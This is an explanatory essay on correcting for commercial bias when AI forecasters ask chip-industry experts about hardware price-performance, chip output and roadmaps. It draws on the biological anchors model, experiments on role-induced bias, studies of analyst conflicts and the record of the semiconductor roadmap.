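# Correcting for commercial interest when hardware experts are asked for AI forecasts

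## What do AI forecasters ask hardware experts, and what do those experts stand to gain?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depend on forecasts of computing hardware. Companies train modern AI systems by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable systems. So a forecaster predicting what AI will be able to do in 2035 needs some idea of what chips will cost by then and how many will exist. Few forecasters know this from their own work, so they ask hardware experts or read what those experts publish.

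Most of the people who can answer forecasters' hardware questions work for companies that make chips, buy them or hope to displace the current makers. They have a commercial interest, meaning that they or their employers stand to gain or lose from the forecast itself or from a decision it informs. These forecasts reach decision-makers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for governments, argues that limits on chip production are unlikely to stop the largest AI models from growing at current rates before 2030, provided investment holds up. It also cites an expert survey whose median forecast is that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

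### What forecasters ask for

The most basic quantity is price-performance, the number of computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI hardware, estimates that it has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the dominant designer.

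Small differences in wording matter. The 49% figure uses the price of the chip module alone, while another series from Epoch AI includes the server around it. Some forecasters ask about falling cost instead of rising performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of how fast AI is getting cheaper, uses an estimate that the cost of a fixed level of hardware performance falls 30% a year. This equals price-performance growth of 43% a year, since 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43. An expert who confuses the two rates will be off by 13 percentage points even without a commercial interest.

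Energy efficiency, measured in operations per second per watt, matters because electricity can limit a data centre before money does. Rahman reports that the energy efficiency of leading machine-learning hardware improves by 40% each year (*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*).

Forecasters also ask about chip output. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year through 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and more chips a factor of 1.65. The second factor was based partly on figures from companies with a commercial interest. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most advanced chips, had announced that it would expand advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to memory) 1.6-fold a year. SK Hynix, a memory maker, projected the same growth in demand. Dean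 expected both figures to be exceeded and growth to reach twofold a year, then lowered the estimate to account for manufacturing difficulty. TheResulting 1.65 was almost the same as the companies' 1.6.

Forecasters also ask about data-centre capacity and spending. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, asked a panel about the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, those of 100 megawatts or more. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024.

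Manufacturing milestones are harder for an outsider to guess. *Demonstration of Expert Elicitation as a Tool in Critical Technology Assessment* (Morgan, 2023) reports interviews with seven experts on what might follow today's standard silicon transistor. Each expert picked the two or three candidate technologies they knew best, rated each one's stage of development, and estimated the cost of advancing it. For three candidates, the experts thought it would cost roughly $100 million to demonstrate the technology alongside an older chip process and roughly $1 billion to show that it could work commercially.

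### From hardware to a date for AI

The best-known example of these numbers at work is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would need, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. Better algorithms shrink that requirement over time. Against it Cotra set the computation available for one training run:

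computation available = operations a dollar buys × dollars spent on the largest training run

Both terms on the right are hardware-market forecasts. Cotra projected that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that spending on the largest run would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040. Over those fifteen years, the computation a dollar buys grows 64-fold and the budget grows 100-fold, so the available computation grows 6,400-fold. The model gave a probability of about 46% that the required computation would be affordable by 2050.

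Cotra thought the hardware price forecasts were the estimates in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken". She had neither read the industry's technical forecasts "nor interviewed any hardware experts on this question". In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later tested how much such inputs matter. They kept Cotra's model and its biological assumptions, but used forecasts of prices, spending and algorithmic progress from superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments. The model then gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Most of the change came from slower price declines and slower growth in spending, though the tournament's near-term price forecasts soon looked too pessimistic.

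Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra's own inputs for hardware price and spending were close to the later data. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which ran at 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%. So a careful outsider can sometimes forecast hardware without the experts, and interviewing them is unlikely to fix a model whose main error is in something other than hardware.

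### Why a modest bias matters

Because growth compounds, a small error in the growth rate leads to a large error in the forecast date. If price-performance grows by a fraction g each year, it takes ln(N) / ln(1 + g) years to rise N-fold.

| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Multiple after 10 years | Years to rise 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 | 26 |
| 36% | 2.3 | 22 | 22.5 |
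| 40% | 2.1 | 29 | 20.5 |
| 49% | 1.7 | 54 | 17 |
| 66% | 1.4 | 159 | 14 |

An expert who believes annual growth will be 30% but forecasts 40% shortens the predicted wait for a thousandfold improvement by almost six years. The exaggeration would be hard to detect by comparing the forecast with past growth, because Epoch AI's interval for recent growth is 30 percentage points wide.

How much this changes an AI forecast depends on what else is growing. Astral Codex Ten puts recent growth in "effective" computation, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, at 10.7-fold a year. At that pace a thousandfold increase takes 2.9 years, and assuming hardware growth of 30% a year instead of 40% adds about five weeks. That difference matters far more once spending levels off, as Cotra assumed it eventually would at about 1% of the largest economy's output.

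A biased answer about chip output could do more damage over the next few years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI computing power will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. A thousandfold increase takes nine years at the faster rate and thirty-one at the slower. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes those machines. Its staff and customers are the obvious people to ask how soon the shortage will limit chip output, and they all have a financial stake in the answer.

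### Why the informed people are mostly commercial

Much of the relevant knowledge stays inside the firms. *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2018) observed that industry, not academic research, drives the work of shrinking transistors and building chip plants. The plants cost tens of billions of dollars, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) adds that running one takes specialised know-how that is hard to copy, especially for reaching an economic yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work).

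Outsiders have to estimate the figures that companies don't disclose. TSMC does not directly disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' figures. For the price of one advanced wafer, it uses a range of $17,000 to $22,000. Most chip designers don't publish unit sales either. Epoch AI estimated from Nvidia's revenue that the company had shipped about 2.5 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, then compared this with a public statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which implied 3 million. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells some of the data that companies keep private, such as wafer counts and yields by chip.

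### What they stand to gain

Experts' most personal stake is their salary and shares. An engineer paid partly in company stock gets richer if investors believe in rapid growth, and one who publicly contradicts the employer's product plan may face some awkwardness at work.

The employer's stake depends on whether it sells or buys chips. A seller wants customers to expect a lot from its next chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and Huang has named a price of $30,000 to $40,000, so each sale that an optimistic forecast brings in is worth a lot. Buyers have mixed motives. A company that rents or runs AI systems has reason to talk demand up so that suppliers build more capacity, but it would rather seem less keen when negotiating prices. Forecasters still use buyers' numbers. Epoch AI has drawn on OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts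 of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. The IBM Institute for Business Value and SEMI, the industry's trade association, surveyed 800 executives at chip buyers and suppliers, and the buyers expected demand for AI chips to grow 50% to 70% by 2028.

Commercial rivalry can bias an expert's answer even when everything the expert says is true. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e chip delivers more than twice as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But the comparison uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners and the price Nvidia's customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Engineers at Google and Nvidia could defend different ways of counting the price.

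Investors gain when others share their optimism about the chip companies they own or their pessimism about the ones they bet against. University researchers have interests too. Morgan presented the transistor interviews, in which experts answered questions about the technologies they knew best, as a possible guide for allocating research money under the US CHIPS and Science Act. Someone who has spent ten years on carbon nanotube transistors has a reason to find them promising and cheap to develop.

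Lobbying may involve the largest sums. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of unsold stock and AMD wrote down $800 million, part of which it later recovered. A firm that wants export controls lifted has a reason to predict that Chinese manufacturers will catch up despite them, while one seeking subsidies may prefer to predict that domestic production will fall behind without help.

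Hardware experts' commercial interests can favour pessimistic forecasts as well as optimistic ones, depending on the exact question. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), an essay sceptical of fast AI progress, quotes chip experts, including an Intel general manager, who doubt that anything will displace the silicon transistor by 2047. The essay treats their doubt as especially credible because they had "every incentive to overhype the future". But Intel has invested heavily in silicon transistors, so it benefits from a forecast that they will last.

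### Ranges, calibration and bias

A single number doesn't show how sure the expert is, so forecasters usually ask for several percentiles. Suppose an expert gives 20%, 35% and 50% as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for annual growth in price-performance. The expert thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that growth will be below 20%, an even chance that it will be below 35%, and a one-in-ten chance that it will exceed 50%.

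Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the events occur. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's 10th-to-90th percentile range contains the truth about 80% of the time. A single forecast can't show whether an expert is calibrated. Morgan notes that experts of all kinds are routinely overconfident, meaning they give ranges so narrow that the truth falls outside them too often.

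Overconfidence can produce errors in both directions, whereas bias pushes them in one. Averaging reduces random error but does not reduce bias. If n experts make independent errors with standard deviation s around a figure that is b too high, the expected squared error of their average is b² + s²/n. If ten industry experts give growth forecasts that run five points high on average and scatter by six points, their average will typically miss by 5.3 points (the square root of the expected squared error). Asking a hundred of them only reduces this to 5.0, but may make the forecaster much more confident. Bias also compounds when inputs are multiplied. Two inputs that are each 10% too high give a product 21% too high, while one that is 10% too high and one that is 10% too low nearly cancel.

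Affiliation bias is the average error in forecasts from experts with a given affiliation, meaning the type of organisation that employs or funds them. Measuring it requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, because a difference between groups doesn't show how wrong either group is. If chip-company staff forecast 40% growth and academics forecast 30%, the affiliation difference is ten percentage points, but the academics may be the ones who are wrong.

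Asking only people with nothing at stake would avoid the bias but could make the forecast less accurate. Suppose a forecaster finds four such people, who know less than the insiders and whose answers scatter by fifteen points. Their average will typically miss by 7.5 points, which is worse than the average of the ten biased insiders. If the forecaster can remove half of the insiders' bias, the insiders' typical miss falls to 3.1 points. These numbers are invented, and the outsiders could do better with different ones.

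There is some real evidence that insiders know things worth having. Steinmeister and Pauly (2024), in *Human Vs. Machines*, compared statistical models with quarterly sales forecasts by chip-industry members, who can see customers' orders and the state of contracts. The best model's squared error was 33% higher than the insiders'. But when the models also received the first month of the quarter's sales, which the insiders had probably seen already, the best model's error was 36% lower. At least part of the advantage was early access to data, then, and a forecast one quarter ahead is a long way from one for 2040. (Steinmeister also lists an affiliation with the chip maker Infineon.)

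Leaving insiders off the panel would still let their interests influence the forecast. Dean started from projections by TSMC and SK Hynix, and Epoch AI checks its Nvidia estimates against remarks by Nvidia's chief executive. An independent forecaster who relies on sources like these picks up the companies' views indirectly, which makes those views harder to notice and correct for.

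## How does a commercial interest change an expert's forecast?

Suppose an engineer at a chip company forecasts that price-performance will grow 40% a year, and it grows 30%. The engineer may have expected 30% but said 40% to help the company. Years of working on the company's products may have made 40% seem likely. Or the engineer may have reasoned fairly from test results that turned out to be unusual. Anyone who wants to correct the next forecast needs to know which happened, because discouraging lies won't correct an honest mistake.

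It helps to write the forecast as a sum:

report = outcome + information error + belief distortion + reporting distortion

The information error is the error an impartial expert would make with the same evidence. The belief distortion is how far an interest shifts the expert's private opinion, and the reporting distortion is the gap between that opinion and the answer the expert gives. Each can be negative. If the correct forecast was 30%, the engineer's data pointed to 33%, loyalty raised the private estimate to 38%, and the engineer reported 40% for the company's sake, the errors are three, five and two points.

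A commercial interest changes a forecast through the two distortions. But affiliation bias also includes any information error that colleagues share. A chip company's staff could all be too optimistic without any motive to be, because they have seen the same misleadingly good prototype.

### Saying something other than what one believes

Most obviously, an expert may lie to change a decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain exceeds some threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is above the threshold, an honest forecast is enough to get the hall booked. Otherwise the forecaster has to exaggerate, but only by enough to cross the threshold. Boutilier's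 business example is a company division that misreports demand for certain products to attract research money.

Lies of this kind should appear only where an answer could affect a decision. A forecaster could test for them by randomly dividing experts into two groups, telling one that the answers will inform a subsidy decision and the other that they won't. Answers that cluster just past a known threshold would also be suspicious. Outsiders rarely see what an expert privately believes, though ExxonMobil's internal climate projections are an exception.

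Experts can also mislead by keeping quiet. Chip-company staff often have to keep unannounced products confidential, and securities law further limits what they can say. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) describes the US "quiet period" of the early 1990s. For 25 days after a company first sold shares to the public, the banks that had handled the sale could not publish earnings estimates or opinions on the company's value.

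An average forecast is biased when the experts with bad news decline to answer. Suppose five insiders privately expect a new chip on time and five expect it two years late, so the average expected delay is one year. If three of the pessimists say nothing, the average falls to about seven months, though nobody has lied. An expert who repeats the company's published schedule to avoid revealing a problem biases the average in much the same way. Two signs of this would be refusals concentrated on unannounced products and forecasts that jump as soon as the company makes an announcement.

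There is a contrarian case for listening to experts with a conflict of interest. *Conflict or Credibility*, a paper on investment-bank analysts, argues that their favourable reports signalled good inside news that the risk of legal liability kept them from stating outright. If something similar is true of chip experts, a forecaster who ignores everyone with a commercial interest will lose some information.

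### Looking good

Forecasters also care about their reputations, even when no product or policy depends on the answer. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who all have the same information and beliefs. Some of their clients watch accuracy closely, while occasional clients go to whoever did best last time. The economists publish a range of forecasts that resembles the true probability distribution.

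For example, suppose ten forecasters all think there is a 60% chance that growth will be 30% and a 40% chance that it will be 50%, and those who are right split a prize. If all ten say 30%, each can expect 6% of the prize, while anyone who switches to 50% has a 40% chance of taking all of it. Once six say 30% and four say 50%, each can expect a tenth of the prize, and no one gains by switching. A survey would then show a wide spread of forecasts, even though all ten hold the same view.

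In the working-paper version, Bennett, Geoum and Laster also predict that the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity will stray furthest from the consensus. They found support for the model in twenty years of published forecasts of US economic growth. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster's, yet many forecasters kept departing from it.

Concern for reputation can also push forecasters towards the consensus. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modelled a forecaster who wants to seem well informed to an audience that takes forecasts at face value. Such a forecaster moves their forecast closer to what everyone already expected, because an unusual forecast that turns out wrong suggests poor information. In their model of a contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins, forecasters instead have an incentive to differ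 from the consensus.

Comparing the same people's signed and anonymous forecasts would help reveal either habit. The spread of published forecasts alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who over-reacts to news can look like one who seeks publicity. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual professional forecasters typically over-react to their own news, and they explain this by how people form beliefs. Reputation probably matters most for hardware forecasts that carry a name, such as a chief executive's conference speech or a consultant's report, and least for an engineer's anonymous survey answer.

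### Coming to believe it

The best evidence on how an interest distorts beliefs comes from experiments, because researchers can assign the interest at random. In experiments that began in 1993, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and their colleagues had students negotiate over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Each student represented one side, and both sides read the same file. Before negotiating, the students predicted what a judge had awarded and were offered a small reward for accuracy.

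The first study in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018) had 160 student participants. Those on the motorcyclist's side predicted an award of $38,953 on average, and those on the driver's side predicted $24,426. The judge had awarded $30,560. Both groups were wrong in their own favour, but the midpoint of their averages was only about $1,100 too high.

In a later experiment, described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), some students knew their side before reading the file, while others learned it only after reading the file and predicting the award. Negotiations broke down more often when students had known their side from the start. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment with largely similar results. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*,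 conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. If so, this is a problem for anyone questioning a hardware expert, because an engineer who has spent ten years reading research as a company employee can't go back and read it as an outsider.

Telling the students about the bias did not reduce it. They expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried this with some of 98 business students. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it, although the smaller figure has a standard error of about $6,000.

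The bias also develops quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used data from 391 law students who had acted out a Supreme Court case in class, with roles assigned at random. Over half of the students who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who argued against it. Most classes had received their roles less than an hour earlier. Reminding some students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

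These students could have publicly supported their side while privately doubting it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this more directly. They divided people into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. The agents first gave advice that both the buyer and the seller could see. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private valuation, and received a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million.

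The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. That $7.8 million gap was slightly larger than the gap of about $7 million in their open advice. If the agents had been exaggerating for their clients, the private gap should have been smaller, though the $3 reward gave them little incentive to abandon a position they had just defended. The agents also had little idea how biased they were. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. Agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, were biased too.

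### Do professionals do better?

Professional training does not remove the effect. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. The experts used two standard instruments to rate how dangerous each offender was. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. At the largest difference, the average prosecution expert would give a higher score than about 80% of defence experts.

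The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that the experts attended a two-day workshop and agreed to provide paid consulting in exchange, so the work would have seemed ordinary to them. Another of the association's articles, *Predicting Sexual Crime*, reports that their bias toward the side that retained them was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments.

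Moore and colleagues found a smaller effect among 139 auditors from a large accounting firm. They asked the auditors to judge five difficult accounting cases. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

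The bias could be larger in technical forecasts than in a classroom, because hardware experts live with their roles for years and a question about 2035 leaves a lot to judgement. It could also be smaller, because a lawyer's role gives them a reason to want a particular answer, while an engineer estimating operations per watt may not think of the question as having sides. Engineers also get regular measurements that can correct them. The forensic result suggests that bias will be smallest for near-term quantities with an agreed way of counting and largest for questions such as when a new kind of transistor will be "ready". We can't tell from these experiments how many percentage points the bias adds to a forecast of chip growth.

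### Differences that need no distortion

People choose their employers, so a physicist who expects optical chips to take over is more likely to join an optical-chip start-up, and might make the same forecast at a university. Spamann points out that this kind of self-selection also affects studies of practising lawyers. Chao and colleagues describe one in which 481 US litigators estimated their chances of reaching their minimum goal in a pending case. The median estimate was 70%, but only 56% of the litigators reached their goal. The gap could have arisen because taking a side made them optimistic, because they accepted cases they already overrated, or because they were overconfident in general.

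Researchers can't randomly assign engineers to chip companies, so the closest substitute is to compare engineers' forecasts before and after they join one. If an engineer's forecast was already optimistic before the move, selection is the more likely cause of the optimism. If the forecast becomes more optimistic afterwards, the employer probably contributed.

An expert's forecast may also change because the employer supplied new information. Staff mostly see their own firm's orders and test results, which can mislead even an honest person. For example, customers may order the same chips from two suppliers during a shortage, planning to cancel whichever order arrives later. Staff at both suppliers will then see more demand than exists. Showing all the experts the same data and asking them again can test for this. If the gap between their forecasts closes, it came from differences in information,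 but otherwise it needs another explanation.

Experts can also bias a forecast unintentionally by repeating an internal planning figure. If a company loses $3 for every chip it fails to supply and $1 for every chip it can't sell, it should plan for the 75th percentile of demand. An employee who gives that figure when a survey asks for the median will overestimate demand. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* shows that this is hard to detect from past errors, because standard tests can barely distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who considers errors in one direction worse. Asking for several percentiles would at least show which one the expert had in mind.

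### Why one survey cannot separate the causes

Each expert in a survey gives one answer, which isn't enough to solve an equation with four unknowns. Comparing two groups removes the outcome, which is the same for everyone, but the remaining gap combines the groups' differences in all three kinds of error. In the earlier example, chip-company staff forecast 40% growth and academics forecast 30%. Each row below fits the staff's answer equally well.

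| Explanation for the staff's answer | Outcome | Information error | Belief distortion | Reporting distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They exaggerate | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| They have persuaded themselves | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| They saw unrepresentative data | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| They are right | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for the outcome would show whether the staff were right. If they were wrong, it would not show why.

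Researchers can learn more when they have both outcomes and a good comparison group, as Michaely and Womack did. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter handles the sale, and one of the bank's own analysts often rates the shares afterwards. Underwriting is lucrative, and analysts who helped to win underwriting business typically earned bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't. Michaely and Womack studied 391 US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 and found 214 "buy" recommendations, 112 from underwriters' analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. Over the following year, the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended returned 5.3 percentage points less than those of companies of similar size, while the shares that other analysts recommended returned 13.1 points more.

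The recommendations of underwriters' analysts did no better than everyone else's, even though these analysts had examined the company before the sale and might have been expected to know more. Differences in skill between banks don't explain this, because 12 of the 14 main brokers did better when recommending companies that were not their clients. Underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had recently been falling, which is when a client would most want help. Investors seem to have discounted their advice a little, but not enough.

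This is strong evidence of affiliation bias, but it doesn't fully establish the cause. Michaely and Womack cite surveys in which about 75% of executives called the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation key factors in choosing an underwriter, so some companies may have picked a bank because its analyst already overrated them. Share returns also don't show what the analysts believed. But an internal Morgan Stanley memo from the period set out a policy of making no negative comments about clients, so some analysts probably reported more favorable views than they held.

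Analysts are more like hardware experts than law students are, since they make forecasts about real companies for a living. But a favourable rating can directly win business for the analyst's bank, while an engineer's answer to an anonymous survey earns the employer almost nothing. The study is therefore a better guide to what chip companies and their bankers publish than to what the companies' engineers tell a researcher in private.

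### Which way to expect the bias

The table below shows which way each party's forecast might be biased, based on what that party stands to gain. These are hypotheses, and data on actual forecasts could prove any of them wrong.

| Who answers | Question | Expected error | Reason | Interest pulling the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Demand for AI chips | Too high | Customers order early and investors value the company more | Missing a public sales target hurts the share price |
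| Chip seller | Launch date of its next chip | Too early | Customers wait for it and don't buy a rival's | Customers may stop buying the current chip |
| Chip seller opposing export controls | Progress of Chinese chip makers | Too fast | Controls look futile | Investors prefer weak rivals |
| Chip buyer | Its own future demand | Too low | Sellers find it harder to charge high prices | Suppliers may build too little capacity |
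| Manufacturer seeking a subsidy | Domestic output without the subsidy | Too low | The subsidy looks necessary | Customers want a secure supply |
| Start-up with a new kind of chip | How long standard chips will keep improving | Too short | Investors look for alternatives | Its own chips may need the same factories to improve |
| Academic seeking a grant | When the technology they study will be ready | Too early | The field looks promising | A technology that is nearly ready may not need grants |
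| Investor betting against chip shares | Demand for AI chips | Too low | Prices fall when others sell | Prices need to stay high until the bet is in place |

Given the last column, applying one correction to everyone with the same affiliation is risky. A purchasing manager who wants a low price now but fears a shortage later might understate demand for next year and overstate it for 2030. Opposing interests can also cancel out, so a company's forecasts may each be distorted even if they look unbiased on average.

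The direction of the bias depends largely on who the expert thinks is listening. Suppose a forecaster lowers a chip seller's estimate of Chinese output because the company is lobbying against export controls. If the company's staff had shareholders in mind when they answered, their estimate was probably already too low, and lowering it further increases the error.

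## How accurate have chip companies' public forecasts been?

Only some of the numbers chip companies publish about the future are forecasts, meaning somebody's opinion about what will happen. A target is a result an organisation wants to reach. A schedule is a date it has promised to customers. Guidance is what a listed company tells investors to expect from its own business, usually over the next quarter or year. A company can honestly set a target it has only a 30% chance of reaching. If it misses, the forecaster who used the target as the median in a model made the mistake, not the company.

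One document often contains several kinds of forecast. In a press release of July 2026, AMD (2026), Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, scheduled its MI500 chips for 2027 and forecast that its markets would be worth about $2 trillion in 2030. The legal notice at the end classes both as "forward-looking statements", which US law partly protects from lawsuits. In the slides for the same event, AMD (2026) said it had no duty to update such statements, so an old forecast can stay in circulation long after the company has stopped believing it.

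### The industry's shared roadmap

The longest record comes from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which chip makers, suppliers and researchers wrote together from the late 1990s until 2016. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) gives the affiliations of 833 contributors, of whom 445 worked for chip makers and 185 for their suppliers.

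The roadmap's contributors did not settle whether they were forecasting. They called their numbers "targets" and warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat them as certain, but they also called them "current best estimates" of when each technology would arrive. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, listed "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the project's tensions in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002). The committee in charge deliberately set ambitious overall targets as a "top-down business incentive", because the technical groups tended to be conservative about their own fields. The cover of *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) carries a promise to disregard commercial considerations about individual products. That rules out favouring one firm, but the whole industry gained if suppliers and investors believed that progress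 would continue.

The roadmap's best-known forecasting error concerns clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Kahng's slides reproduce the 2001 projections of 3.1 gigahertz (GHz) in 2003, 4.0 in 2004, 6.7 in 2007, 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016. The projections were almost exactly right at first, as Intel's fastest desktop chips reached 3.2 GHz in 2003 and 3.8 GHz in 2004. Then heat stopped the increase, and processors in 2016 still ran at about 4 GHz, a seventh of the projected speed. The 2007 edition cut the expected growth from about 17% a year to 8%, three years after speeds had levelled off.

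*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) attributes this kind of optimism to people who assumed technical solutions long before anyone had developed them and who overlooked important limits. Its second example is a 2004 quantum computing roadmap that forecast 50 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) by 2012. IBM announced a 50-qubit machine in 2017. The roadmap was written mostly by academic and government physicists, so forecasts can be too optimistic even without a chip maker's commercial interest, though physicists do want research funding.

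The same industry was too pessimistic about how quickly chip features would shrink. According to Kahng, the 1994 roadmap projected that features would shrink by 30% every three years, but manufacturers shrank them that much every two. Gargini and Doering (2002) reported in *A high-level view* that the industry had reached the 130-nanometre generation in 2001, a year earlier than the 1999 roadmap projected. They led the ITRS while working for Intel and Texas Instruments.

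The contributors responded by speeding up their projections, but they overcorrected on one important dimension, the length of a transistor's gate. The gate switches the current, and a shorter one generally switches faster. The 1999 edition projected a gate length of 20 to 22 nanometres in 2014. The 2001 edition moved the schedule up by several years, projecting 13 nanometres in 2013 and 9 in 2016. The process Intel introduced in 2014 had gates about 20 nanometres long, in line with the 1999 projection.

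In the last edition, the errors changed direction again and the forecast dates were too late, at least going by product names. *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* records that the 2015 roadmap put the "7-nanometre" generation in 2019, the "5" in 2021 and the "3" in 2024. Manufacturers began selling chips under those names one or two years earlier. But the names had become marketing labels that no longer matched any length on the chip, so a company could partly meet the date by choosing what to call its product.

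### Dates for particular technologies

Schedules for a specific process or machine have been less accurate. Intel first expected to ship 10-nanometre processors in 2016. In July 2015 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, moved the date to the second half of 2017, and in April 2018 he moved volume production to 2019. The chips arrived in volume that year, three years later than Intel first expected.

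Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, used in the ASML machines whose shortage may limit AI chip output, took longer still. In 2001 a consortium that included Intel unveiled a prototype, and Intel expected the first processors made this way in 2005 or 2006. Samsung and TSMC began volume production with it in 2018 and 2019. The two delays were related, so counting them as independent failures overstates the evidence. Without the new machines, Intel had to print its finest 10-nanometre layers in several passes, which made defects more likely.

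The delay also slowed chip progress less than the roadmap's contributors would have guessed. Kahng's slides show the older optical lithography lasting until the 65-nanometre generation, but engineers extended it to 7 nanometres. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) describes Huawei's supplier SMIC still making AI chips this way. This may explain why feature sizes arrived early while particular machines arrived late. A broad measure such as feature size can improve through any technique that works, even if one machine is behind schedule.

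Both delays fit the earlier guess that chip sellers name launch dates that are too early. But these delays are famous because they were so long, and few people remember products that come out roughly on time. AMD's Helios system, a rack of 72 AI chips, was on track to be one of those products. AMD announced it in 2025 for release the following year, and by August 2026 it was in production, with first shipments due before the end of September, according to GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year* (2026).

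### Is Moore's law dead?

In September 2022 the chief executives of Nvidia and Intel disagreed about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said it was dead while answering complaints about the price of new graphics cards. About a week later Intel's Pat Gelsinger said it still held, and predicted that a single chip package would go from 100 billion transistors to a trillion by 2030.

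Each company stood to gain if people believed it. If transistors no longer get cheaper, Nvidia's higher prices look unavoidable, and customers should pay for better chip design, which is what Nvidia sells. Intel was trying to attract outside customers to its factories and hoping for subsidies under the CHIPS Act, which had become law the month before. Those factories would be a poor investment if shrinking transistors was no longer worthwhile.

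Huang and Gelsinger were also forecasting different things. Huang's complaint was about cost, while Gelsinger's prediction was about the number of transistors in a package, which can hold several chips. Gelsinger's prediction is on course so far. Steady tenfold growth over eight years would reach about 316 billion transistors after four, and AMD's slides give 320 billion for the MI455X, launched in 2026. But AMD reached that number partly by putting more silicon in each package, and Gelsinger conceded in 2023 that doubling now took closer to three years.

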